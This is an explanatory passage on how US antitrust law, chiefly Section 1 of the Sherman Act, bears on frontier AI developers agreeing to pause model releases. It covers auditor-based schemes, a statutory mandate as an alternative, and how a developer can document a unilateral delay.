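Even without a new law, developers could lose less from a delay if they all agreed to wait. US antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements between competitors, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning the companies can't defend them by citing their benefits.

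A joint promise by developers not to release models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026) doubts that a safety argument would justify it, even under the rule of reason (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding endangered the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might see catastrophic risks differently, but developers would have to spend years in litigation to find out, and a private claimant who wins can collect three times its losses.

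A company that delays a model on its own faces little risk under Section 1, because there is no agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI could each hold back a model in the same month, for their own reasons, without breaking this rule, but the risk would grow if they discussed it first.

Felstead considers a scheme in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. He finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers, unless one company's failed test also stops its rivals. The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose has a similar weakness, because it could stop releases only after a set number of developers had signed.

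The law firm Holland & Knight notes that wording also matters, since a court would view an agreement to slow development together very differently from one to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. Amodei has acknowledged the antitrust risk and suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. A law requiring every developer to stop at a stated danger level would largely remove that risk, because companies would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement with competitors.

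Until Congress passes one, a developer can protect itself by deciding on a delay first, recording its own safety reasons, and telling its rivals when it tells the public. It should also avoid promising to wait only as long as its rivals do, because a regulator could read that as an offer.
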